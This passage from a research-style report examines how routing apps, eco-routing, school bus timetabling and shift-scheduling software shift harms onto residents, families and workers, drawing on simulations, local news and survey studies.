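| Rome | 10–14% fewer | 26% to 34% | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service; at high adoption, four of six services exceed the level without apps |

In Rome, emissions rose at high adoption by 9.1% with Bing, 4.6% with Mapbox, 2.2% with Google Maps and 0.5% with TomTom's fastest routes. In light traffic, the services mostly reduced emissions even at full adoption, by 2–5% in Florence and 7–11% in Milan, though three of them raised emissions slightly in Rome.

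The difference between the cities seems to depend on which roads the apps favor. In Florence they moved cars to an arterial road with room to spare, and emissions fell until it filled up, while in Rome they moved cars to roads that were already busy. Rome also offers drivers fewer alternatives. In *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) scored 56 cities from 0 to 10 on how many separate routes drivers can choose from without going far out of their way. Rome scored 6.4, against an average of 7.5, partly because its ring road draws in so many routes.

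An experiment on an artificial grid shows that concentrating traffic on fewer roads need not be harmful. When all the cars had the same origin and destination, they used fewer roads as adoption rose, and emissions kept falling. When a second stream of cars crossed the first, emissions stopped falling at high adoption because the two streams delayed each other at the intersections.

Two assumptions make the simulations more likely to show apps concentrating traffic. First, the program multiplies each road's travel time by a random number between 1 and 5, and drivers without an app choose the route that is fastest by these altered times. This scatters them over many roads, so almost any app that sends people down the same fast roads will appear to concentrate traffic. (Maximum factors of 3 and 7 gave similar results, but the errors were random in every version.) Second, the services supplied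 routes for typical traffic at that hour, and these routes did not change when a jam formed in the simulation, whereas a live app would send some drivers around it. Cornacchia and colleagues argue that feedback between apps and traffic would probably make concentration worse, but the Berkeley models, in which app users respond fully to delays, suggest that it could also spread traffic out.

### Google's users in Salt Lake City

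Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, also used SUMO to simulate traffic in Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020. In the first run, every car followed a route that Google had observed in its users' location histories. In the second, a random group of cars took the fastest route in current simulated traffic, and the other cars kept their original routes. The number of cars in the random group equaled the number of navigation requests Google Maps had received in that period.

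Cars in the rerouted group cut their travel time by 6.5% and their CO2 emissions by 1.7% on average. Those whose route changed cut them by 12.5% and 3.4%, so roughly half of the group must already have been on the best route. Some of those drivers may have been using an app in the first run, in which case the simulation understates how much an app helps them.

Google's researchers give no figures for how long everyone else's trips took. The simulation also does not match real traffic closely. At rush hour, simulated trip times differed from recorded ones by about 25% (root mean square), which is several times the saving. Comparing two runs of the same simulator cancels some of that error, but it is hard to know how much.

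### How all of these results can hold

The Salt Lake City averages cover people who followed the app, the Italian averages cover every car, and the Berkeley results describe roads. A driver who leaves the I-210 for a surface road can save several minutes while adding traffic for the people who live along that road, but an average like Google's would include only the driver's minutes.

The emissions results are also compatible if Google's users were a modest share of Salt Lake City's drivers, since the Italian cities also benefited at that level of adoption. Google's researchers expected the savings to grow as congestion returned after the pandemic. In Milan, savings were larger in heavy traffic than in light traffic, but in Rome, several services increased emissions when heavy traffic was combined with high adoption.

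The remaining disagreement is over whether apps push traffic off the main roads, as in Los Angeles, or onto them, as in Italy. Much of this probably comes from different assumptions about how people drive without an app. An app can only show side streets to drivers who know only the freeway, but it mostly shows the freeway to drivers who wander at random. Google's recorded routes are a more realistic starting point than either assumption, but its paper does not break down the results by type of road.

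Whether traffic concentrates or spreads out also determines who is harmed. Cornacchia and colleagues worry about neighborhoods beside highways and arterials, which get more noise and fumes when traffic concentrates. Spreading the traffic out, as they recommend, would help those neighborhoods but harm quieter streets. Their diversity measure rises when even one car uses a street that previously had none.

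### Scenic, safe and simple routes

Replacing travel time with another objective moves the harm to other places. Johnson, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Beautiful…but at What Cost?*, generated about 5,000 random trips in each of San Francisco, New York, London and Manila and compared the fastest routes with three alternatives:

- **Scenic routing** picked the prettiest of up to 1,000 fast routes, judging beauty by the words people attached to photos and tweets from each place. It took cars off highways and sent them around parks and through popular districts. In San Francisco the time spent on highways fell by 70%. On trips of 10 to 11 kilometers, scenic routes had four or five more turns, which raises the risk of accidents.
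- **Safety routing** avoided the tenth of census tracts with the most crime for their size, except on highways. The researchers tested it only in San Francisco and New York. In San Francisco, the areas that gained traffic had a median household income about $15,000 higher than the areas that lost it. In New York, traffic shifted toward poorer areas.
- **Simplicity routing** minimized complicated intersections and put more cars on highways.

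Some of these effects depend on which trips the researchers chose. Scenic routing in San Francisco moved traffic to less wealthy areas when the trips were random, but to wealthier areas when they were real taxi trips. The method also ignores congestion, so a road around a park stays just as fast no matter how many cars use it. Johnson and colleagues found no major side effects of this kind in the routes from Google Maps and MapQuest, which were most similar to the simple routes, but they could not test Waze.

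### Saving fuel

Google Maps has offered lower-emission routes in the US since 2021. The mismatch is easier to judge here than with noise on side streets, because the feature is meant to reduce emissions and a simulation can check whether it does.

*How Does Eco-Routing Affect Total System Emissions?*, by Cotta Antúnez and Levin (2022), showed that total emissions can rise because many drivers are trying to reduce their own, a version of Braess's paradox. Suppose a shorter road saves a driver 100 grams of CO2, but the extra car slows 300 others and makes each of them emit half a gram more. Total emissions rise by 50 grams, but an app that minimizes each driver's own emissions would still recommend the road. They also found increases on some models of real city networks. If such increases occurred in practice, the app's objective would be misspecified by the operator's own standard.

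More recent results are more favorable to eco-routing. In *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated user equilibria for commuters in six US cities, first with every driver minimizing travel time. They then had every driver minimize a mix of time and carbon, weighted 90% toward carbon. Emissions fell in all six cities, but average trips became longer.

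| City, 2025 | Change in emissions | Change in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −8.4% | +13.6% |
| Philadelphia | −3.4% | +1.6% |
| Pittsburgh | −3.2% | +4.1% |
| Dallas | −3.0% | +1.6% |
| Miami | −2.8% | +5.8% |
| Denver | −2.5% | +5.0% |

Drivers in San Francisco would spend about three more minutes on a 23-minute trip, and under the fastest population growth the increase in travel time would reach 31% by 2050. In the simulation, drivers cut carbon emissions mainly by taking shorter routes, which then became congested. Widening 0.46% of the road links, at these bottlenecks, cut emissions by a further 3% and travel time by 28%.

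A small weight on carbon may even save time. Zhang (2016) found that delays and emissions fell on one urban network when drivers considered both, because they then had more reason to avoid congested roads. Shi and colleagues found the same in Pittsburgh under high population growth, with one-fifth of the weight on carbon, but they describe such cases as rare.

In all of these studies, each driver still takes the route that is best for that driver. Minimizing total emissions would require also counting the emissions each route causes in other cars. *Vehicular Communication and Mobility Sustainability* (2019) mentions an earlier model that did this for fuel and used about 36% less than a user-equilibrium model. Shi and colleagues did not calculate the lowest possible total emissions, so it is unknown how far above that level their six cities were. The University of Minnesota Center for Transportation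 Studies' *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* describes a project, led by Levin, to estimate the extra emissions in other cars quickly enough for a live app.

Closing that gap could be bad for residents. Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021), in *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*, simulated about 19 million daily trips in the San Francisco Bay Area under three objectives. Residential streets in San Jose carried 4% of the miles driven when each driver minimized their own travel time, 5% when the program minimized everyone's total travel time, and 11% when it minimized total fuel. Minimizing fuel also raised delays on those streets from 62 vehicle-hours a day to 900 and doubled the share of schools near busy roads from 9%.

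The fuel formula helps explain this. In the formula, fuel use per mile is lowest at about 39 mph, and it is lower at a steady 25 mph than at a steady 65 mph. The formula uses only the average speed on each road, so it omits the fuel that cars burn stopping and starting at intersections, and the real optimum might use residential streets less. The same simulation predicted far fewer highway accidents under the fuel objective, but it did not estimate accidents on the other roads, where the traffic had gone.

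### Behavior and harm outside the model

All of these simulations assume that people take the routes the program assigns, but Google's recorded trips showed that drivers often choose differently. Like the highway example, the simulations also keep the number of trips fixed, so they overstate the savings in time and CO2 if faster trips bring more people onto the roads.

Cornacchia and colleagues consider experiments on real roads impractical, partly because a company testing its own app would not see what other drivers do. Google's later experiment in ten cities shows that a company can at least test a change in its own routing.

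The simulations' largest omission is harm to residents. Total CO2 is no substitute, because a gram of CO2 warms the climate equally wherever a car emits it, while noise and danger depend on the street. Emissions on each road are more useful because, in the Italian simulations, their correlations with noise and local pollutants were above 0.99. Kuncheria and colleagues went further by counting the schools within 250 meters of busy roads, but did not estimate illness or injuries among the children.

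## Reports from towns, residents and schools

Residents, councils and local newspapers have recorded some of the harm that the simulations leave out, along with how the companies answered complaints.

### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, lies a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York City. Drivers had cut through it for decades to avoid the bridge queue, but police chief Tom Rowe said navigation apps were now steering thousands of cars a day into the borough, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets* (Rojc, 2018) reported that some residents could not get out of their driveways in the morning. In December 2017 the council voted to close 60 streets during the morning and afternoon rush to anyone with no business in town. It later set the penalty at $200 or up to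 15 days in jail.

With only 18 officers, Rowe could not stop drivers one by one. He told the New York Times, in a remark that Courthouse News repeated, that he planned to work with the apps and "put these streets out of play." This part succeeded when Waze changed its map to show the closures, and Rowe told the Butler Eagle that the company had been "extremely helpful."

Leonia's streets became calmer, according to a CityLab report summarized in *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018). But parents complained that police stopped them on the way to school, residents had trouble inviting visitors from out of town, and shops lost customers. By mid-February the borough had promised friendlier signs. Its attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance, so the signs and the apps' maps probably caused most of the calming.

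Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia every working day, sued in January 2018, and the state's Department of Transportation joined the case in June. In August Judge Bariso struck down the ordinances because Leonia had never obtained the state's approval, which New Jersey requires for any local traffic rule that affects a state highway. The closures covered every side street on the eastern side of one such highway. CBS News reported that the borough had to tell Waze and other apps that the streets were open again.

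Leonia passed two replacement ordinances in September and asked Bariso to reconsider or suspend the ruling. He refused in October. In his written opinion in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Bariso (2018) found "no tangible harm" to residents beyond time spent in traffic, since they could leave for work or school a few minutes earlier. He thought drivers passing through would lose more if the closures stayed. The borough had not pleaded any harm in its motion, so he did not consider and reject evidence of noise or danger. Still, he measured the residents' loss in travel time, as a routing engine would have.

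### What an app will accept from residents

Waze followed the same rule elsewhere. *Cities Seeking New Weapons in the Battle Against Waze-Induced Traffic* (Brasuell, 2017) reports that Los Altos Hills, California, asked the company in 2017 to remove three roads from its map, and Waze refused. The city then put up "No Thru Traffic" signs, and Waze stopped sending drivers there. A resident of Lithia Springs, Georgia, posted a *Request for help* on Waze's forum and was told that Waze "cannot restrict traffic where it is not already legally restricted" and to ask local government instead.

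So a town can give the app a new constraint but cannot change its objective. By 2016 Waze had received many complaints, and its head of communications, Julie Mossler, responded that "the traffic has to go somewhere." The harm to residents was therefore a known trade-off by then at the latest. Waze has a reasonable argument for not removing streets from the map on request, since doing so would shift traffic from the neighborhoods that complained most to those that complained least. But this rule also means that residents depend on a council with both the will and the legal power to act, and Leonia's council had the will but not the legal power.

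Timothy Connor of Takoma Park, Maryland, tried to change the app's behavior himself. Steve Hendrix told his story in a June 2016 Washington Post article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Roadworks had pushed drivers onto Connor's street, where parked cars left a single lane, and one afternoon he counted a vehicle every two seconds. He complained to the city's police and public works departments. He put out two plastic figures warning drivers to watch for children, but a car hit one and somebody stole the other. His city councilman asked Google to note the official detour, but none of these efforts stopped the traffic.

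Connor then began reporting fake wrecks and speed traps every rush hour. Within two weeks his reports stopped appearing on the map. Mossler explained that after a fake accident report "the next 10 people are going to report that it's not there." The app can also detect when a user filing a report is not moving, and the company suspends users it suspects of tampering. City Monitor reports that residents of quiet streets across the US have kept traffic away with fake reports, but it names no street where this lasted, and Connor's firsthand account is evidence against this claim.

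Traffic fell when the roadworks ended, but according to Connor it remained three or four times as heavy as before they began, because some drivers had learned the shortcut and kept using it. If he is right, correcting the app afterwards would not have returned traffic to its earlier level.

### Turn bans in Brookhaven and Bellevue

Brookhaven, a suburb of Atlanta, first considered partly closing the streets that commuters used to get around a busy road. The city feared that closures would cause a rush-hour jam, according to *Brookhaven neighborhood studies traffic* (Kinch, 2016), so in August 2016 the council voted unanimously for turn bans instead, to be studied for six months. The plan also included 12 speed humps and 19 "bump-outs." Councilman Bates Mattison called it "a test of technology." Rough Draft Atlanta (2016) reported him as saying that Waze had told him it would show the part-time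 bans as permanent, which would keep app users out even when the turns were legal.

In February 2017 the city put up signs at three intersections banning left turns from six to nine in the morning, and police began by handing out warnings. By then there was some doubt about how much the app had contributed to the traffic. When Reporter Newspapers (2016) tried Waze around the area in September 2016, it sent drivers down quiet streets in Buckhead, Dunwoody and Sandy Springs, but not into the Brookhaven neighborhood where residents were protesting. The app may have behaved differently on other mornings, or many of the drivers may have been following habit or each other.

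Bellevue, Washington, published before-and-after evidence, which most of these disputes lack. It banned certain evening turns into its Woodridge neighborhood in July 2018 and studied traffic that October and the following May. According to the city, left turns at one of the main entrances fell by 75–80%, traffic decreased on most streets, and the apps stopped routing drivers through the area. The city made the bans permanent.

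These counts are good evidence that a turn ban works. They are weaker evidence about the apps, because police also issued more than 340 citations, and a driver who stopped turning left may have feared a fine or received different directions. A ban does not always work. Southern Shores, a beach town in North Carolina, tried locals-only signs and barricades without solving its problem, according to The Drive's *Communities Are Telling Waze To Stop Sending Traffic Through Them*.

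### How much of the traffic came from apps

Leonia's mayor, Judah Zeigler, told CBS New York that the apps were directing 8,000 "incremental vehicles" onto side streets. Establishing that number would require traffic counts from before and after the apps came into use, similar bridge traffic on both dates, and a way to tell drivers following an app from drivers who already knew the shortcut.

Hendrix's article gives a less believable figure for Brookhaven, an increase of 45,000 cars a day on some residential streets. At the rate Connor counted in Takoma Park, one car every two seconds, a single street would need 25 hours to carry that many, so the figure must be either a total for several streets or wrong. Mattison himself said the apps had not created the traffic; population growth had overwhelmed the main intersections, and the apps showed drivers a way around them.

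National statistics provide plenty of numbers, but they reflect everything that happened in the same years, not just the spread of navigation apps. City Monitor reports that traffic on London's minor roads rose from 6.6 billion vehicle miles in 2009 to 10.4 billion in 2019, a 58% increase, while traffic on the main roads barely changed, and it blames navigation apps. But minor-road traffic across the UK grew by little more than a quarter, although drivers everywhere could download the same apps. Something else must have differed between London and the rest of the country, possibly how the figures were compiled.

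Britain's Department for Transport estimates traffic on minor roads by counting cars at a sample of sites and scaling up the result. It revises earlier years' estimates when a larger survey shows that the sample had become unrepresentative. A modest error in the sample can look like a large change in how people drive. City Monitor notes that navigation companies have released little of their routing data, which could answer the question much better than road counts.

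None of this casts doubt on the residents' accounts of blocked driveways and honking, and the simulations of Los Angeles also make diversion onto local roads plausible. But these reports don't show how much changing the app would help a town.

### Changing the inputs from outside

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, generalize tactics like Connor's into a method they call *protective optimization technologies*. The people a system harms usually cannot change its objective, and the operator may have no reason to change it for them, but they can change some of the inputs. The designer of a protective technology assumes that the system will keep optimizing its objective, and looks for the easiest change to the inputs that makes the output that best meets that objective also good for people outside the system.

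"POTs: Protective Optimization Technologies" gives examples of how people can counter the effects of such software, including Uber drivers who all switch off the app for a while to raise fares, job applicants who edit their résumés to get past automated screening, and fake devices that simulate a traffic jam in Waze. For Leonia, New Jersey, where Waze sends highway traffic through local streets, the paper proposes slowing certain streets with speed bumps, stop signs or lower limits until every route through town takes at least as long as staying on the highway. A standard optimization program finds the shortest total length of road that the town would have to alter. The analysis assumes that Waze diverts drivers whenever the town route is faster, because the researchers did not know its actual algorithm.

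On a map of Leonia, cars start cutting through the town once highway traffic slows to about 31 mph. If the town can increase the travel time on each road segment by up to 25%, it keeps the cars away until the highway slows to 26 mph. Increases of up to 75% lower that threshold to 19 mph. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, increases of up to 75% lower the threshold from 16 mph to 10 mph.

Slowing a town's streets to keep through traffic away also slows residents' own trips within town. The delay was worse in Lieusaint than in Leonia. In the earlier example of the highway and the side street, residents would have to double the time it takes to drive the empty street, from 15 minutes to 30, to keep every car away. All 4,000 drivers would then be back to a 30-minute trip. If the highway comes to a complete stop, no number of speed bumps will keep drivers off the side street.

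Kulynych and colleagues also acknowledge that the traffic will probably go somewhere else, perhaps to the next town. If that town also tries to divert it, the places with the most money and expertise are likely to succeed, and those that most need protection may end up with the traffic. As a small safeguard, New Jersey law requires a municipality to notify its neighbors before it adopts a rule that affects their roads. No such notice is required before someone files a false accident report. False reports also degrade information that other drivers rely on, including drivers who have never been near the street in question.

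Given these drawbacks, a protective technology is a poor substitute for a say in the objective, though people can use it without the operator's consent. Kulynych and colleagues add that an operator's countermeasures can reveal its interests. Waze's response to Connor reveals less than they might hope, because even a company that cared a great deal about residents would have to remove false accident reports from its map.

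### A bridge that was no longer there

Navigation software can also have wrong inputs by accident, and the consequences can be much more serious than traffic delays. In September 2022 Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, after driving off a bridge that had partly collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google the following year, alleging that Google Maps had directed him across the bridge and that a local resident had reported the collapse through the app's correction form two years before he died. The state police found no barriers or warning signs at the edge.

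If the lawsuit's account is correct, the fault was in the map data rather than the objective. The routing engine was set to find a quick way home, which is what the driver wanted, but its map still contained the bridge. Marking the road as closed would have corrected the route. The map had the opposite error in the case of the Nottingham gate, where it treated an open road as private.

The Hickory case was more than a simple malfunction because a resident had allegedly sent Google the correct information. Google had no reason to keep the error. The resident only needed someone to check the report and act on it, whereas Connor's neighbors wanted something that conflicted with other drivers' wishes.

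### Boston's school timetable

In 2016 Boston's public schools spent $120 million on busing nearly 30,000 students, according to The Regulatory Review. The district held a competition for a better way to plan the routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Its routing program worked, and in the summer of 2017 the district cut its bus fleet by 7%.

The team also built a model to choose every school's starting time. Buses can serve several schools in a morning if the schools start at different times, so the timetable largely determines the cost. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* estimates that the new timetable would have saved another $12 million a year. The share of high school students starting before eight would have fallen from 74% to 6%, which matters because teenagers learn better with later starts. The share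 of elementary school students getting out after four would have fallen from 33% to 15%.

The proposed timetable was also fairer. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, writes that under the existing timetable, a start between eight and nine was the most common only among white students, and just 39% of them had one. Under the plan, about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group would have had one.

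However, the plan would have changed start times at 85% of schools, by a median of one hour. Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. When the district published the timetable in December 2017, more than 8,000 people signed a petition against it, and parents brought signs reading "Families over algorithms" to a meeting. Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan later that month. He said it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules" than officials intended, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

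This timetable never took effect, so the evidence is of harm that families expected. The program performed well on the objective the district gave it, and the dispute was over that objective. Goodman suggests that the team could have rerun the model with more weight on stability, but that this would have meant less equity. Keeping every school's current time as far as possible would have been much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of leaving omitted attributes as they are. It would not have been neutral in Boston, because it would have protected the families who already had the best times.

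Chang's remark suggests that officials also overlooked how much disruption they were proposing. Their consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff and included 17 public meetings, but they asked people about goals in general. A parent who agreed that teenagers should sleep later did not learn until December that this meant a 7:15 start for a six-year-old. Families also had no way to try other settings of the model or to appeal the result for their own school.

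Members of the MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. Two civil rights groups, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the timetable, because poorer households are less able to rearrange their days. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have accepted the timetable as better on the whole if they had understood what it optimized. The civil rights groups' objection casts doubt on this explanation, since a parent can understand the timetable's goals and still be unable to change a work shift.

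### Louisville's bus routes

Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, had a severe shortage of bus drivers. It hired a company called AlphaRoute to design a bus network that could carry more than 60,000 children with just over 600 drivers. The district also spread its schools over nine starting times, up from two, between 7:40 and 10:40 a.m. On August 9, 2023, the first day of school, children got home hours late, and the last one got off the bus just before 10 p.m. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that parents who could not find their children called the police. The district canceled classes for days.

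Nobody in Louisville wanted this outcome, and it would have been a bad one however people's interests were weighted. Prismatic Services, the auditors the school board later hired, attributed it to poor execution, according to WDRB. AlphaRoute delivered the completed routes around July 17, which left about half the usual time for corrections. The auditors found that the routes left out two schools and about 1,500 students who had kept their places under an older assignment plan. Some stops were unsafe, and some routes didn't account for the equipment that disabled students needed. The district's transportation director had asked beforehand to take part in the planning, but the district refused.

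AlphaRoute disputes much of this. It called the finding about the two schools "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 students lacked a stop, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). It also said that district staff caused the delays by adding 5,000 stops to the finished plan without allowing time for them. The auditors replied that staff added the stops because the plan was incomplete. Either way, the drivers received a plan that did not fit the children they had to carry. Emails might have shown who knew what, but the auditors found surprisingly few from July and August. One district leader told them that staff felt encouraged to text, which they thought was less exposed to public-records requests.

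*AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, attributes the failure to the target number of routes instead. The district cut its routes from 730 to 600, which leaves each remaining route with about 22% more to do on average, and some with far more. The point about risk is fair, and better software alone might not have prevented the first day's failure. But the target came from the number of drivers. With so few drivers, the district could have longer routes, more spread-out school hours or fewer passengers, and a competent plan would have shown the drawbacks of each before August.

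The delays continued after the first week. Federal investigators examined 24 school days that October and November and found that Black, Latino and multilingual students missed more class time than others because of late buses, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). In April 2024 the school board approved cuts to busing for magnet schools, which draw students from across the district, to reduce the number of passengers. Before the vote, three board members told WDRB that they supported the cuts reluctantly, and a fourth worried about the effect on minority students. The board had publicly discussed the harm to families who would lose their buses, and accepted it.

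## Surveys and payroll records on unstable schedules

In Boston, civil rights groups objected that poorer households are less able to rearrange their days. One reason is that many hourly workers have employers who set and change shifts at short notice to follow forecast demand, a practice called *just-in-time scheduling*. *Shifting Hours* (Stepick, 2022), a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that standard workforce data greatly underestimate how common unstable schedules are. Much of the detailed evidence comes instead from the Shift Project, a survey of US service workers led by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett.

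### Finding workers through Facebook

No public list of hourly workers at large chains exists, so researchers cannot draw a random sample of them. The Shift Project instead recruits survey respondents through Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at adults who work for particular companies, and offers them a chance to win an iPad. *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett, 2018) reports the results from June 2016 to October 2017. Facebook displayed the advertisements about five million times, and 1.2% of the displays led to a survey that was at least partly answered. The final sample was 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large retail and food-service companies.

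People who respond to an advertisement for a survey may be unusually unhappy with their hours. Schneider and Harknett weighted the answers to match the demographics of service workers nationally, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. They therefore also varied the advertisements, with one mentioning too few hours and another overwork, to check whether the link between schedules and health depended on which advertisement people had answered. *Uncertain Time* (Choper, Schneider and Harknett, 2019) reports that earlier findings from the survey held up after corrections for this kind of bias.

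The Shift Project's results, which come from people recruited through advertisements, can be checked against the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a government survey that follows a representative group of Americans born in the early 1980s. About half of the workers in each survey had no control over their schedules. The Shift Project's respondents were somewhat more likely to have more than a week's notice (64% against 57%), but their hours varied more from week to week (35% against 24%). The comparison is rough because the surveys cover different ages and years, but it gives no sign that the advertisements attracted mainly people with unusually short notice.

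*How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider, Bruey and Harknett, 2026) gives figures for 2023 to 2025. In the table, a *clopening* is a closing shift followed by the next opening shift, and all figures except the first refer to the past month.

| Workers' experience | 2016–2017 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two weeks' notice of schedule | 63% | 59% |
| Worked on call | 26% | 26% |
| Worked a clopening | 50% | 42% |
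| Employer changed a shift's timing | – | 63% |
| Employer canceled a shift | 13% | 15% |

The later survey included logistics and hospitality workers, so the fall in clopenings may partly reflect a different mix of jobs. Nearly nine in ten workers in that survey had at least one of the five experiences. In that total, a worker who gets ten days' notice of a regular shift counts the same as one whose employer cancels a shift that morning.

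### Health, jobs and marriages

In a research brief, Schneider and Harknett (2019) compared workers who had recently had a shift canceled with workers who had not, adjusting for wages, household income, usual hours, time in the job and demographics. Workers with a canceled shift more often reported psychological distress (64% against 43%), poor sleep (82% against 72%) and unhappiness (43% against 26%). In *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020) analyzed a later Shift Project survey of more than 16,000 workers and also linked unstable schedules to waking up tired and having trouble falling asleep.

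Schneider and Harknett's model predicted that ending on-call shifts would reduce distress among the affected workers by 15 percentage points, far more than recent minimum wage increases would. *Do Unpredictable and Unstable Work Hours Reduce Subjective Wellbeing?* (2026) similarly found that the association of unstable hours with well-being was one to two times as large as that of family income.

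These predictions treat a correlation as an effect, although the 2018 paper states that its estimates "are not causal". Workers described their schedules and their health in the same questionnaire. A distressed worker may miss shifts and then get worse hours, and a badly run store may cancel shifts and also make people miserable in other ways. Still, the details fit a causal explanation fairly well. Conflict between work and home life accounted for more of the association than money trouble did. Compared with workers who had at least two weeks' notice, those with less than a week's notice were more distressed, but those with one to two weeks' notice were not.

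Following the same workers over time at least establishes that their schedules preceded their job changes. Choper and colleagues surveyed 5,174 workers in 30 cities in spring 2017 and contacted them again about seven months later. Just under half responded, and 1,725 gave complete answers. Short notice and on-call shifts made workers more likely to leave their jobs, partly because of dissatisfaction and conflict between work and home. Changing jobs tended to lower their earnings. The version of the study published in 2022 uses data from 1,827 workers.

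Even so, managers might give the worst schedules to people they expect to leave. To address this, Bergman, David and Song (2021) used time-stamped work logs from home health nurses to isolate the schedule volatility caused by coworkers taking time off. A coworker's time off can disrupt a nurse's week but is unlikely to be related to that nurse's own plans to quit. More of this volatility still made nurses substantially more likely to quit, though the extra work created by a coworker's absence could explain some of the effect.

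Harknett, Bruey and Kuhlman (2026), in *Predictably Unstable?*, studied 6,918 service workers who were married or living with a partner, using surveys from 2019 to 2024. They counted how many of the five practices in the table each worker had experienced, and checked about nine months later whether the couple was still together. Dolan (2026), in *Unpredictable work schedules increase the risk of romantic breakups, new study finds*, reports the results:

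| Couples still together at follow-up | None of the five practices | Four or five practices |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 94% | 82% |
| Living together, unmarried | 87% | 75% |

The difference between 6% and 18% of marriages ending is very large for nine months. Among married workers, the gap was 12 percentage points for men but only 4 for women. Some people may have both unstable jobs and unstable relationships for other reasons, so Harknett and colleagues also predicted each worker's schedule from their employer, time in the job, age and education. Workers with worse predicted schedules were also more likely to see their marriages end. This makes personal circumstances a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out, because they can affect where people work and how long they stay. The survey didn't record how long couples had been together or what hours the other partner worked.

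### Less pay and less idle time at LanguageLine

In 2025, during a downturn, LanguageLine switched to NiCE's scheduling product for its interpreters. The Shift Project's data do not show what happens when a particular company installs new software, but Huo describes the experience of Yves Valerus, a Haitian Creole interpreter in Brooklyn. Valerus could have a normal schedule on a Thursday and learn by the end of her shift that she had unpaid time off on Friday. She was the full-time worker whose income from the company fell by 18%. She supports three children, and she paid her internet bill before her utilities because she needed the connection for work.

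Such short notice made it hard to find other work for the empty hours. LanguageLine's code of conduct also barred interpreters from working for other translation services, even while the company was cutting their hours.

LanguageLine attributes the cuts to "headwinds facing our entire industry", including new federal policies, and says it had to adjust schedules because volumes were lower than expected. But interpreters told Huo that their breaks between calls had shrunk from one or two minutes to a mandatory 15 seconds. A drop in calls alone should have lengthened the breaks, so the shorter breaks suggest that the company cut staffed hours by a larger percentage than calls had fallen, assuming that calls lasted about as long as before. Software that matches staff more tightly to forecast demand would have this effect, but so would a manager's decision to pay for less idle time. Huo doesn't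 say when the breaks shrank, so the change may have begun before the new software arrived. LanguageLine responded that it "absolutely and categorically" does not want its interpreters to work this intensely.

### What last-minute changes cost employers

Sales records can show costs that a wage bill leaves out. In *Call to Duty* (2021), Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou analyzed 1,444,044 transactions at 25 restaurants of a US casual-dining chain. The records covered nine months, according to the University of Miami (2020). They distinguished shifts that managers assigned at short notice, mostly two days ahead, from requests made on the day.

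*New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue* (INFORMS, 2021) reports that when managers asked servers without notice to stay past the end of their shifts, their customers' bills fell by an average of 4.4%. These servers put less effort into selling extra dishes and more expensive options. INFORMS, the professional society whose journal published the study, stresses that short notice and no notice had very different effects.

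Whether a restaurant loses money by asking a server to stay late depends on the alternative. Suppose a server stays two more hours and serves six parties that would normally spend $50 each. If each party spends 4.4% less, the restaurant loses $2.20 per party, or $13.20 in sales. Asking the server to stay was still worthwhile if the restaurant would otherwise have turned some of those parties away. But if the manager could have scheduled someone for those hours in advance at the same wage, the restaurant lost the $13.20 unnecessarily. A program that minimizes wages would rate the two ways of staffing those hours equally.

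That would be misspecification by the employer's own standard, because the employer cares about sales and the program's objective omits them. Employers may well have overlooked this cost. They have less excuse for overlooking the harm to workers, at least in retail, where New York's attorney general investigated 13 major companies over such scheduling in 2015. A large chain that still schedules this way has probably accepted the harm as a trade-off. It may also have misjudged its gains, since sales rose when Gap stores tried steadier schedules in an experiment.

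Replacing workers who quit is another cost. *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn* (Gallino and Apaolaza, 2026) analyzed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that turnover depended on a mix of predictability, fairness, managers' flexibility and local conditions. The best warning sign that workers would quit might be short rest between shifts at one store and unapproved requests for time off at another. A chain that applies the same scheduling weights at every store could therefore target a problem that some of its stores do not have.

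### Managers and software

Store managers can *override*, or change, what the software proposes. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo studied these overrides in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (2022). The research became a chapter of Kwon's dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), which presents overriding an AI scheduling tool as a way for managers to raise their store's labor productivity. Overrides may help because managers know about things missing from the forecast, such as a street closure outside the store on Saturday.

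Higher productivity is good for the store but may not be good for the staff. A manager who overrides the schedule can raise output per hour by bringing in another cashier before a rush, or by sending two people home without pay when the shop is quiet. Overrides can therefore cause or correct the instability that workers report.

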